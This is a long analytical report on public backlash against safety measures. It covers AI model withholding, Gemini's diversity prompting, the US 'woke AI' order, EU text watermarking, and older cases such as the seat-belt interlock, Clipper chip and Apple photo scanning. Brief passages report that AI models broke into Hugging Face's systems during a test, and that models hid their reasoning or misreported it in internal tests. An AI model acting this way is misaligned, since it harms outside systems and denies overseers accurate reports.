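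The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), an AI researcher began by recalling annoyance that OpenAI had announced GPT-2 without giving researchers a way to study it. The article argued that investors who hear that AI is dangerous will also conclude that it is powerful. That incentive to publicize danger would be a reason for suspicion even if GPT-2 had never existed. Platformer answered other doubts about the break-in, including one reader's argument that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data.

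People did not always hold GPT-2 against the later warning about Mythos. One commenter in *GPT-2*, a discussion AbuAssar (2026) started on the day Fable 5 was released, called that warning a "marketing gimmick" but thought the caution of 2019 had been fairer, because nobody then knew what such models would do. In a column, the law firm Paul, Weiss took the opposite view of Mythos and treated the existence of a model too powerful to release as sufficient proof that AI was not hype.

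Demonstrated capabilities persuaded some people. Willison told readers that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected the caution to be justified this time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had laughed at the worthless security reports AI used to produce, but said they had suddenly become good about a month before the Mythos announcement. He changed his mind because of reports he could check himself, whereas GPT-2's critics had to wait nine months to test the full model.

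The evidence that withholding GPT-2 caused a lasting loss of credibility is mostly anecdotal. A few prominent writers and some anonymous commenters cited it as a reason for doubt, but most had other reasons too. Nobody appears to have measured how many people remember GPT-2, or whether reminding them of it makes them less likely to believe a new warning. A survey could test the second question fairly cheaply by telling half the participants about GPT-2 before showing everyone the Mythos announcement.

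### Doubts among the companies' own staff

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

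The news spread quickly, often in alarmed terms. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) appeared the same day, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) stressed the conflict between researchers and managers. The publicity explanation is less convincing here than it was for GPT-2, because the employees were criticising their own executives, who they feared would put profit before safety. But the sources were anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so readers have to take the central claim on trust, as they did in February 2019. They do have more indirect evidence. Mills pointed out that an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

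OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in had already shown this, since OpenAI had not released the models responsible.

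## How did these complaints reach the law?

Customers who dislike a safeguard can complain or stop using the product, but governments can also ban the safeguard, require it or refuse to buy products that have it. In the United States, a July 2025 presidential order on which AI systems federal agencies may buy described a fault that had appeared in Google's image generator in February 2024. In Europe, the law came before the complaints. The AI Act required companies to mark AI-generated text, and customers complained when Anthropic complied.

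### Gemini's image generator

An image generator learns from captioned pictures and tends to repeat their imbalances. If nearly all its training pictures of doctors show white men, most of the doctors it draws will be white men. Retraining a model on better-balanced pictures is expensive, so developers sometimes change the request instead. In a chatbot, a language model usually expands the user's few words into a fuller description and passes that to the image generator. Developers can give the language model a standing instruction to vary the sex and ethnicity of any people the user hasn't described, so that "a doctor" might become "an Asian woman who works as a doctor".

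OpenAI had announced a similar technique for its image generator DALL-E 2 in July 2022. Users discovered how it worked by asking for a person holding a sign, without specifying the text, and getting signs with words such as "black" or "female" on them. Few people outside the field paid attention, so Gemini was the first widely noticed use of the technique.

Google began letting Gemini draw people at the beginning of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Vikings, a female pope and people of colour in German uniforms from 1943. An instruction to vary race and sex can improve pictures of "a doctor" but make pictures of "a pope" inaccurate, because neither request mentions race or sex but history limits the right answers to the second.

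Google then stopped Gemini from drawing people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked, but outsiders concluded that it involved added instructions, partly because users had got Gemini to reveal its rewritten prompts.

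A few days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that some of Gemini's answers had "shown bias", which was "completely unacceptable", according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes*. So Google and its critics agreed about what had happened but disagreed about the cause, which Google described as an oversight and many critics as ideology. Nobody can tell from the pictures which explanation is right, because a developer who wanted variety and tested too little could produce the same ones as a developer who valued variety above accuracy.

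### An older argument about moderation

Complaints about "woke AI" were already common when these pictures appeared. Elon Musk had warned against "training AI to be woke" in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. In Congress, the argument grew out of a dispute about social media. The House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government had been investigating whether officials pressed platforms to remove posts. In *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), the Judiciary Committee concluded that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in response to White House criticism.

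On 5 February 2024, about two weeks before the Gemini pictures spread, the subcommittee published a report accusing the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, of paying for AI tools to censor online speech "at scale". *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, by subcommittee member Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, describes this report. The tools were meant to help people find and counter misinformation, so the complaint was about AI that judges human speech, whereas Gemini's critics objected to what an AI produced. In a second report, in December 2024, the subcommittee called AI "Censorship's Next Frontier".

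In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025), he asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, to find out whether officials had coerced or colluded with them to censor speech. The committee had asked almost the same question about Facebook. Google mentioned no government pressure in its account of the Gemini pictures, and most of the 16 companies had nothing to do with the pictures. The inquiry is therefore only weakly linked to Gemini, and the committee would probably have turned to AI even without the pictures.

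The inquiry later widened to foreign governments. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and Musk's xAI, that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with "foreign censors" such as the European Commission.

Others used the older dispute as an argument against regulating AI at all. In one document, the Senate Commerce Committee accused the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, of becoming a social media censor, and said that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were now turning to AI. It urged members of Congress who were considering new AI agencies to remember that CISA, too, had started with bipartisan support. This is a large spillover, from moderated posts to any future regulator of AI. But it began with a government agency's dealings with social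 media, so it does little to support Yitz's prediction that people would turn against AI safety because a chatbot had blocked them.

### The order on "woke AI"

The link from Gemini to the executive order is much stronger, because the order describes the episode. President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. Its first example is "one major AI model" that drew Vikings, the Pope and America's founders with the wrong race or sex. The order doesn't name Google, but the description fits Gemini. The second example is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This closely resembles a Gemini answer that people shared in the same weeks as the pictures.

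The order also gives a cause, saying the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, which the order calls one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. The order offers no evidence for this cause and doesn't mention Google's explanation. At the signing, Trump said more bluntly that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

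Trump might well have issued such an order anyway. Three days after returning to office in January 2025, he had signed an order that called for AI systems free of ideological bias and cited no particular model. His administration was also removing diversity programmes across government. Gemini was probably the best evidence for the July order and perhaps made it more urgent, but the policy was part of a broader campaign.

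The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

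The second principle has a large exception, which lets developers include ideological judgements that the user has asked for or can readily see. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. If a company showed users its instruction to vary the people in its pictures, it could arguably keep that instruction, although a picture of a Black Viking might still break the first principle. Anthropic chose a similar remedy for Fable 5 when it made a hidden safeguard visible without changing its target.

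The order's definition of a language model also covers only models that answer in natural language. The main rule therefore does not directly cover image generators, even though the order's first example is about images. Agencies decide for themselves whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI. The rule does not cover products sold to the public either. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" those, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public might change it for both.

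### From the order to contracts

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, 120 days to explain how to apply the principles. The office's director issued the guidance on 11 December, three weeks late. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated the two principles but left out "such as DEI", the order's only example of an ideological dogma.

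Vought's minimum requirements are light. An agency must ask for the company's acceptable use rules, a document describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Most large AI companies already publish the first three. If an agency wants more, it can ask what the safety filters block, how the system prompt handles disputed questions and whether the developer changed the model to comply with foreign regulations. Vought does not prohibit any filter or refusal. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions that May.

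Agencies can also ask for the results of tests for political bias. One common method, which Vought mentions, uses pairs of prompts, such as the same request about a politician from each party. The tester compares the answers for length, tone and willingness to help. Such tests can detect a model that will write a flattering poem about only one of the two politicians. They are less useful when the facts favour one side, because an accurate model will then give unequal answers and the two principles will conflict.

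The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had to turn the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, in March 2026, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI complied. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the second draft, in June, dropped those words, so contractors had to ensure compliance. Nobody can guarantee every answer from a system that picks its words partly at random. If one answer in 100,000 seemed partisan and an agency asked a million questions a month, the contractor would breach the contract about ten times a month. Many contractors also resell models that other companies built and control.

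Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major problems with the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version, which took effect on 19 October, is considerably weaker. The "unbiased AI principles" term has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA also capped what a contractor may owe for removing a system at 25% of the order's value.

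The final clause still reflects part of the original complaint. It lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. But although the policy began with anger at a safeguard, the clause also requires contractors to notify the government within seven days of any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

These terms have other sources besides the woke-AI order. Most of the clause concerns government data and who may use it. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, notes that the first draft appeared soon after the government ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and the company had refused. That dispute gave officials a separate reason to want control over a vendor's restrictions.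 The final clause overrides a contractor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley.

The order was still producing new rules in late 2026. In October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent staff a memo on applying the order's two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). GSA's clause still has to go through formal rulemaking. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final text but worried about how it would work in practice. So far, the order seems to have changed contracts and paperwork more than the models.

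### Research funding and standards

Accusations of censorship did affect public funding, though mostly for research on misinformation. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order on "ending federal censorship". In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would stop supporting research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech, and it began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities. The House subcommittee had accused the NSF 14 months earlier, and the NSF's announcement used the subcommittee's argument, so the connection is fairly well documented. But the accusation came before the Gemini pictures, and the cancelled work dealt mainly with what people post online.

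In its AI Action Plan, published the day Trump signed the woke-AI order, the administration also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. Removing "diversity" fits the complaint about Gemini, and removing "misinformation" fits the argument about social media. Climate change is unrelated to either, which suggests that the list reflects the administration's general politics.

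The same plan recommended investing in ways to understand, control and strengthen AI systems, testing advanced models for risks to national security, and developing NIST's work on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. If officials saw all AI safety as censorship, they probably would not have asked for more of this work. They seem to have cut support for work they associated with policing speech while continuing to support work on security. These documents therefore offer little support for Yitz's prediction that resentment of filters would spread to research on catastrophic risks.

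### The politics of late 2026

The censorship complaint was not the main theme of Trump's best-known statements that autumn, when American politicians were beginning to debate much more powerful models. This suggests that the Gemini episode had not settled how they thought about AI safeguards. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

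By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He still opposed strict rules, but his stated reason in November was competition with China. He also now seemed to use "guardrails" to mean limits on what AI could do, whereas Musk's allies had associated the word with limits on what it could say.

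The bills before Congress were also about danger. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff and the sponsors of a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Senate Commerce Committee had warned about this kind of agency. The discussion draft had one Republican backer and the other two had none, so the old suspicion may still be reducing support for such bills, but Republicans have several other reasons to oppose a new regulator. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

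The censorship framing has lasted best in the rules officials wrote while it was prominent. Pentagon contracting staff were still applying the two principles in October 2026, when the president was talking mostly about other things. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

### Europe's rule on marking AI content

American agencies may ask vendors whether they have changed a model to satisfy a foreign government. Anthropic made such a change when it added a text watermark to Claude to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

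Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that people can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the limits of each kind of content. The law doesn't require watermarks, and its preamble also lists metadata, logs and other methods. A mark must show that the content is artificial but need not identify who asked for it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

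The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing, when it does not substantially change the material a user supplies or its meaning, or when the law authorises its use for detecting or prosecuting crime. A separate rule requires people and organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

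Lawmakers added this law's duty to mark AI-generated text because they were worried about unmarked AI content, not because of the public's experience of watermarks. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered chatbots and deepfakes but had no general duty to mark text. Negotiators added one after ChatGPT had made machine-written text common, and the preamble lists misinformation, fraud and impersonation as reasons. The European Parliament approved the final version in March 2024, two months before Google began watermarking Gemini's text, so resentment of a text watermark cannot have inspired the law.

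A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and the final version in June 2026. The first draft already asked providers to combine several kinds of mark because no single kind was reliable enough. Anthropic disclosed its watermark in August 2026, so the protest by Claude's users came too late to affect either version. Earlier objections could have had some influence, since WITNESS, the human-rights group worried about provenance metadata, was apparently involved in the drafting. But its concern came from years of work on metadata in photographs and video, not from the reception of any chatbot's watermark.

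Masnick noted that the code exempts text a model has only cleaned up or translated. The exception for editing was already in the Act in 2024, so its presence in the code does not show that later objections about the stigma of using AI had succeeded. The same applies to objections about privacy, because the Act never required a mark that identifies the user.

In this case the law shaped the technique's reception. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Commission had proposed giving those systems until February 2027. The fixed deadline meant Anthropic could not wait until its customers wanted a watermark or until everyone could check text for one. Many customers also first heard of the watermark as a European legal requirement, which was bound to annoy those outside Europe.

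But Anthropic itself chose to mark text worldwide and to include translations, which the Act did not require, so some customers were objecting partly to how the company complied. A rival that marked only what the Act covers, and only in Europe, would give its users less to resent.

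## Do safety technologies recover from a bad first use?

Most of the AI disputes described so far are only a few years old, so nobody knows whether the distrust will last. Four other cases have longer or fuller records: a seat-belt device that American drivers hated, a polio vaccine that caused polio, an encryption chip with built-in police access, and Apple's plan to check photos on customers' phones. The vaccine recovered within about two years. The other three never returned in their original form, although parts of each survived.

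### The seat-belt interlock

American cars had to have front seat belts from 1968, but few people wore them. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, wanted carmakers to install air bags, which protect people even if they do nothing, but technical and political problems delayed them. *Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) explains that the agency turned to reminders as a stopgap. From January 1972 it required a warning light and buzzer that stayed on for at least a minute. Drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt behind them or tying a knot in it.

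The interlock, which NHTSA required from August 1973, was meant to defeat those tricks. The engine would not start until the driver had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. Carmakers had only six months to prepare, according to The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had paid for beforehand, which used rental cars. In that study, people wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock and on about 50% in cars with only a buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

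On the road, the interlock worked much better than that study had suggested. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. But Congress reportedly received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement. In October 1974, a new law prohibited the agency from requiring an interlock again.

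The same law barred NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The agency replaced the interlock with a reminder of four to eight seconds, then tested it in rental cars in Phoenix. Of the drivers who got the reminder, 13.1% wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those who got none. Anger at the interlock therefore helped produce a required reminder that had no measurable effect on belt use, although people had also disliked the long buzzer itself.

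Belt use then fell. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a later survey in which only 29% of people in 1974 models wore belts, because so many owners had disconnected the interlock. The rate across all cars was about 20%, and it fell to 14% by 1984. It then rose to 62% in 1992, 75% in 2002 and 91.3% in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

The Transportation Research Board credits most of this rise to state laws, starting with New York's in 1984, and to police enforcement. This is surprising if people hated the interlock because it forced them to buckle up, since fines also force people. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over either interlocks or belt laws with fines, but states passed the laws anyway and most people complied.

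The harm done by the interlock's failure is hard to estimate. The Detroit Bureau's columnist, who thought the device was a good idea ahead of its time, suggested that its failure led to 175,000 unnecessary deaths over 35 years, or 5,000 a year. NHTSA estimated in 2002 that each extra percentage point of belt use saves 250 lives a year. For the columnist's figure to be right, the interlock would have had to keep belt use 20 points higher for all 35 years, but drivers were already disconnecting it in the first few.

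The evidence that the interlock episode changed the behaviour of regulators and companies is stronger. Nearly 30 years later, the Transportation Research Board found both NHTSA and the carmakers still wary of anything the public might find intrusive. When a petitioner asked for longer reminders in 1998, NHTSA replied that it had no authority to require them. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had also largely stopped writing new rules and was recalling defective cars instead, but Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, attribute this mainly to defeats in court, with public fury over belts as one of several other pressures.

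The reminder, the milder technique, came back first. In 2000 Ford introduced one that chimed on and off for up to five minutes, and other carmakers followed. Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012. By the 2022 model year, about 93% of new vehicles had a front-seat warning that sounded for at least a minute and a half, though no regulation required it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) requires a warning that, once the car reaches 10 km/h, sounds until the person buckles up. Carmakers asked for more time to redesign dashboards and test software, and in April 2026 NHTSA moved the deadline to September 2028. They will have had more than three and a half years to comply, compared with six months for the interlock.

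Even the interlock has returned as an option. General Motors' "Buckle to Drive" can keep the car in park until the driver buckles up or 20 seconds pass. Savitz's *Buckle Up* (2024) describes it as standard on most of the company's 2024 and 2025 models. Most owners can turn it off in a menu, according to GM TechLink's *Buckle to Drive Added to More Upcoming Models*. Regulators still may not require an interlock, but since 2012 the U.S. Code's *Title 49* has let them accept one as a way to meet a standard.

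Attitudes seem to have changed as well. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) describes research in which people who had tried interlocks and reminders on short drives found the interlocks no less acceptable. The institute, which insurers fund, also lent cars to part-time belt users who had recently received a ticket. An interlock that limited the car to 15 mph raised belt use by about as much as a reminder that kept chiming. If the two work equally well, Congress's worst mistake in 1974 may have been to ban the long buzzer. The interlock also slowed the car suddenly for two people when it mistook groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger.

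### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955, scientists declared it safe, the US government licensed it, and the country celebrated. By 25 April there were reports of polio in vaccinated children. Investigators traced most of the bad doses to Cutter Laboratories, one of six licensed manufacturers. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April.

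Some of Cutter's doses contained live virus. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* reports that about 164 people were paralysed and 10 died. USC Scalar's *The Cutter Incident* reports 40,000 cases of polio, most of them evidently mild, with 200 children paralysed and 10 killed. The federal investigators Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases to the company's vaccine. The totals differ partly because some include every infection and others only serious illness, and because vaccinated children infected people around them.

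Live virus remained in the vaccine because clumps of material had shielded some of it from the formaldehyde, and manufacturers tested too little of each batch to notice. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a manufacturer that tests 100 doses has a 90% chance of missing it, and would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Both faults could be fixed, the first with better filtering and the second with larger and more sensitive tests.

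On 8 May the surgeon general suspended all polio vaccination, even with vaccine from manufacturers that had not been at fault. Officials began releasing vaccine again within weeks under stricter rules, and the campaign continued that autumn, as Genetic Literacy Project recounts. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Cases varied from year to year even without a vaccine, but a drop of that size persuaded most people that the vaccine worked.

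Parents also had unusual reasons to persist. They had watched polio paralyse children every summer, and many had helped to pay for the vaccine. The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025) describes the annual Mothers March on Polio, whose volunteers had raised $250 million since 1950, funding the trial that led to the licence. The hot stove effect would predict that people turn away for good after one bad experience, but this goodwill, which existed before the first public use, may have prevented that.

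National figures can hide places where trust did not return. A family that knew a paralysed child might have refused the vaccine for years while the overall rate rose. NBER's *The Cutter Incident* outlines a project that will use archives to study how exposure to the disaster affected later vaccination. Uptake also varied for other reasons. Many teenagers thought polio was a disease of small children, and in October 1956 Elvis Presley had his injection in front of photographers to persuade them otherwise.

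In the early 1960s, American doctors largely replaced Salk's polio vaccine with Albert Sabin's, which used weakened live virus and was easier to give because people swallowed it. But Sabin's vaccine paralysed a few people each year, and in 2000 the United States went back to the killed-virus type that Salk had used, despite its disastrous start.

The Cutter incident contributed both to safer vaccines and to a shortage of companies willing to make them. It led to effective federal regulation of vaccines, according to USC Scalar. A court also held Cutter liable for the injuries, although a jury had not found it negligent. Liability without negligence exposed manufacturers to so many lawsuits that several later stopped making vaccines, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate injured people without a normal trial.

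### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones. It would scramble calls so that criminals and foreign spies could not listen, but American police could with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own secret key. The government kept a copy of the key split between two agencies, and investigators would need both halves.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. The block also held the chip's serial number and a checksum, a number the receiving chip used to verify that the block was genuine. If the checksum was wrong, the receiving chip would not work. This was meant to stop people from using the encryption without the part that gave police access.

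In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. On Blaze's equipment this would take about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the block would be useless to the police. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average time to about five years.

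Fixing the checksum would have made Clipper more objectionable to its critics, because their main complaint was that the government would hold the keys at all. They also pointed out that the encryption method was secret, that foreign customers would not buy a phone the American government could tap, and that criminals could use something else. Use of the chip was officially voluntary, but many people suspected that the government would later ban alternatives. Federal agencies bought several thousand of the phones, but few other customers wanted them, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

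Clipper's purpose survived in a law Congress passed in October 1994, which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls. The law provoked much less public anger than Clipper, perhaps because the changes were inside telephone exchanges, where customers never saw them. It did not generally require companies to unlock encryption that customers had added, so it gave the police only part of what Clipper was supposed to provide. Critics of later proposals for access to encrypted messages have repeatedly argued that nobody can build a way in that only the police can use.

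More than 30 years later, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cited Clipper as a warning. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) says that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied within a week. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argued that Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors" and that a hidden way to disable a chip would help hackers.

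Reber was addressing two governments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that the company published the statement in English and Chinese, and CPO Magazine thought it was aimed at American lawmakers at least as much as at China. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers and would have opposed such controls even without a precedent, but Clipper gave it a respectable argument against them.

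Nvidia's retelling also changed the story. Reber wrote that flaws in Clipper could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the flaw that Blaze made famous let users block police access. People tend to drop the technical details once they use a failure as a general lesson.

### Checking where AI chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where the chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to a chip's location, and having the chip respond to a signal.

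The signal option relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion could also explain it.

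Unlike Clipper, a location check would reveal roughly where a chip is, but not what anyone is computing on it. It also needs no switch to turn the chip off. In the statement, Reber argues at length against backdoors and remote shut-off but never discusses location checks, although many readers took it as an argument against those too. The comparison with Clipper is more useful as a warning about what a government might add later than as a description of the proposal.

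The industry's recent objections have been more practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had privately said it could meet the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Even if Foster is right, Nvidia may still think the requirements are unwise.

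In mid-November the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering adding to the Senate's annual defence bill. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treats location checks as a serious proposal and examines whether they would work, what they would cost and how much they would help enforcement. So Clipper's bad reputation has not stopped Congress from considering controls on chips, though it may influence their form.

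### Apple's photo scanning

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code, called a hash, designed to stay the same if someone resized the photo or saved it in another format. It would then compare the hash with a list based on material held by child-protection organisations. Apple said it would use only hashes that were each supplied by at least two organisations in different countries, so that no single government could add a photo.

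The phone would attach an encrypted record to each upload showing whether the picture matched. Nobody, including the owner, could read the result on the phone, and Apple could open these records only when an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies and, if they showed abuse, report the account to the American clearing house for such material. The system would not look for new abuse images or analyze what a picture showed, and it would not run for anyone who had turned off iCloud Photos.

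The threshold was meant to prevent false accusations. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million innocent pictures, but assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, a person with 100,000 pictures would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match. If the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be far below one in a trillion. They might not be independent if someone took a burst of nearly identical photos or made false matches on purpose. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted a version of the software from Apple's operating system and created pairs of unrelated images with the same code. Apple replied that the final system would use a different version and run a further check on its own servers.

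Most critics worried more about how the system could be used later. The phone would compare pictures with a list its owner could not read, and the same software would work just as well with a list of political cartoons or protest photographs. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system wrote that the technology was dangerous because they could find no way to stop a government from changing what the software looked for. Apple promised to refuse any government demand for such a change, but critics doubted that it could refuse to obey a law in a country where it sold millions of phones.

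In September 2021 Apple postponed its plan to scan customers' photos for images of child sexual abuse. It dropped the plan in December 2022, when it also introduced stronger iCloud encryption that would keep even Apple from seeing customers' photos. In 2023 it defended the decision with its critics' argument that scanning for one kind of material could lead to demands to scan for others. The people the system was meant to protect had been less prominent in the debate. In December 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse had been photographed and shared online sued Apple for failing to use the tool it had designed.

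Other companies had been matching photos for years. Microsoft helped develop PhotoDNA, a widely used tool, in 2009, and companies such as Facebook and Google check uploaded pictures on their own servers against lists of known abuse images. In 2020 Facebook made more than 20 million reports to the clearing house, while Apple made 265. People accepted these systems even though the companies could see every picture they checked, but rejected Apple's design, which would have shown it almost nothing about innocent pictures.

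Comparing server-side matching with matching on the phone can't separate the effect of a bad first impression from the effect of a real difference between the systems. The technique and purpose were nearly the same, and server-side matching began quietly, with few users ever having reason to notice it. But where the matching happens also matters. People expect a company to have some control over files on its own computers, while they regard a phone as their property. Matching on the phone could also work on encrypted files and on pictures that never leave the device, so a government would gain more from taking it over.

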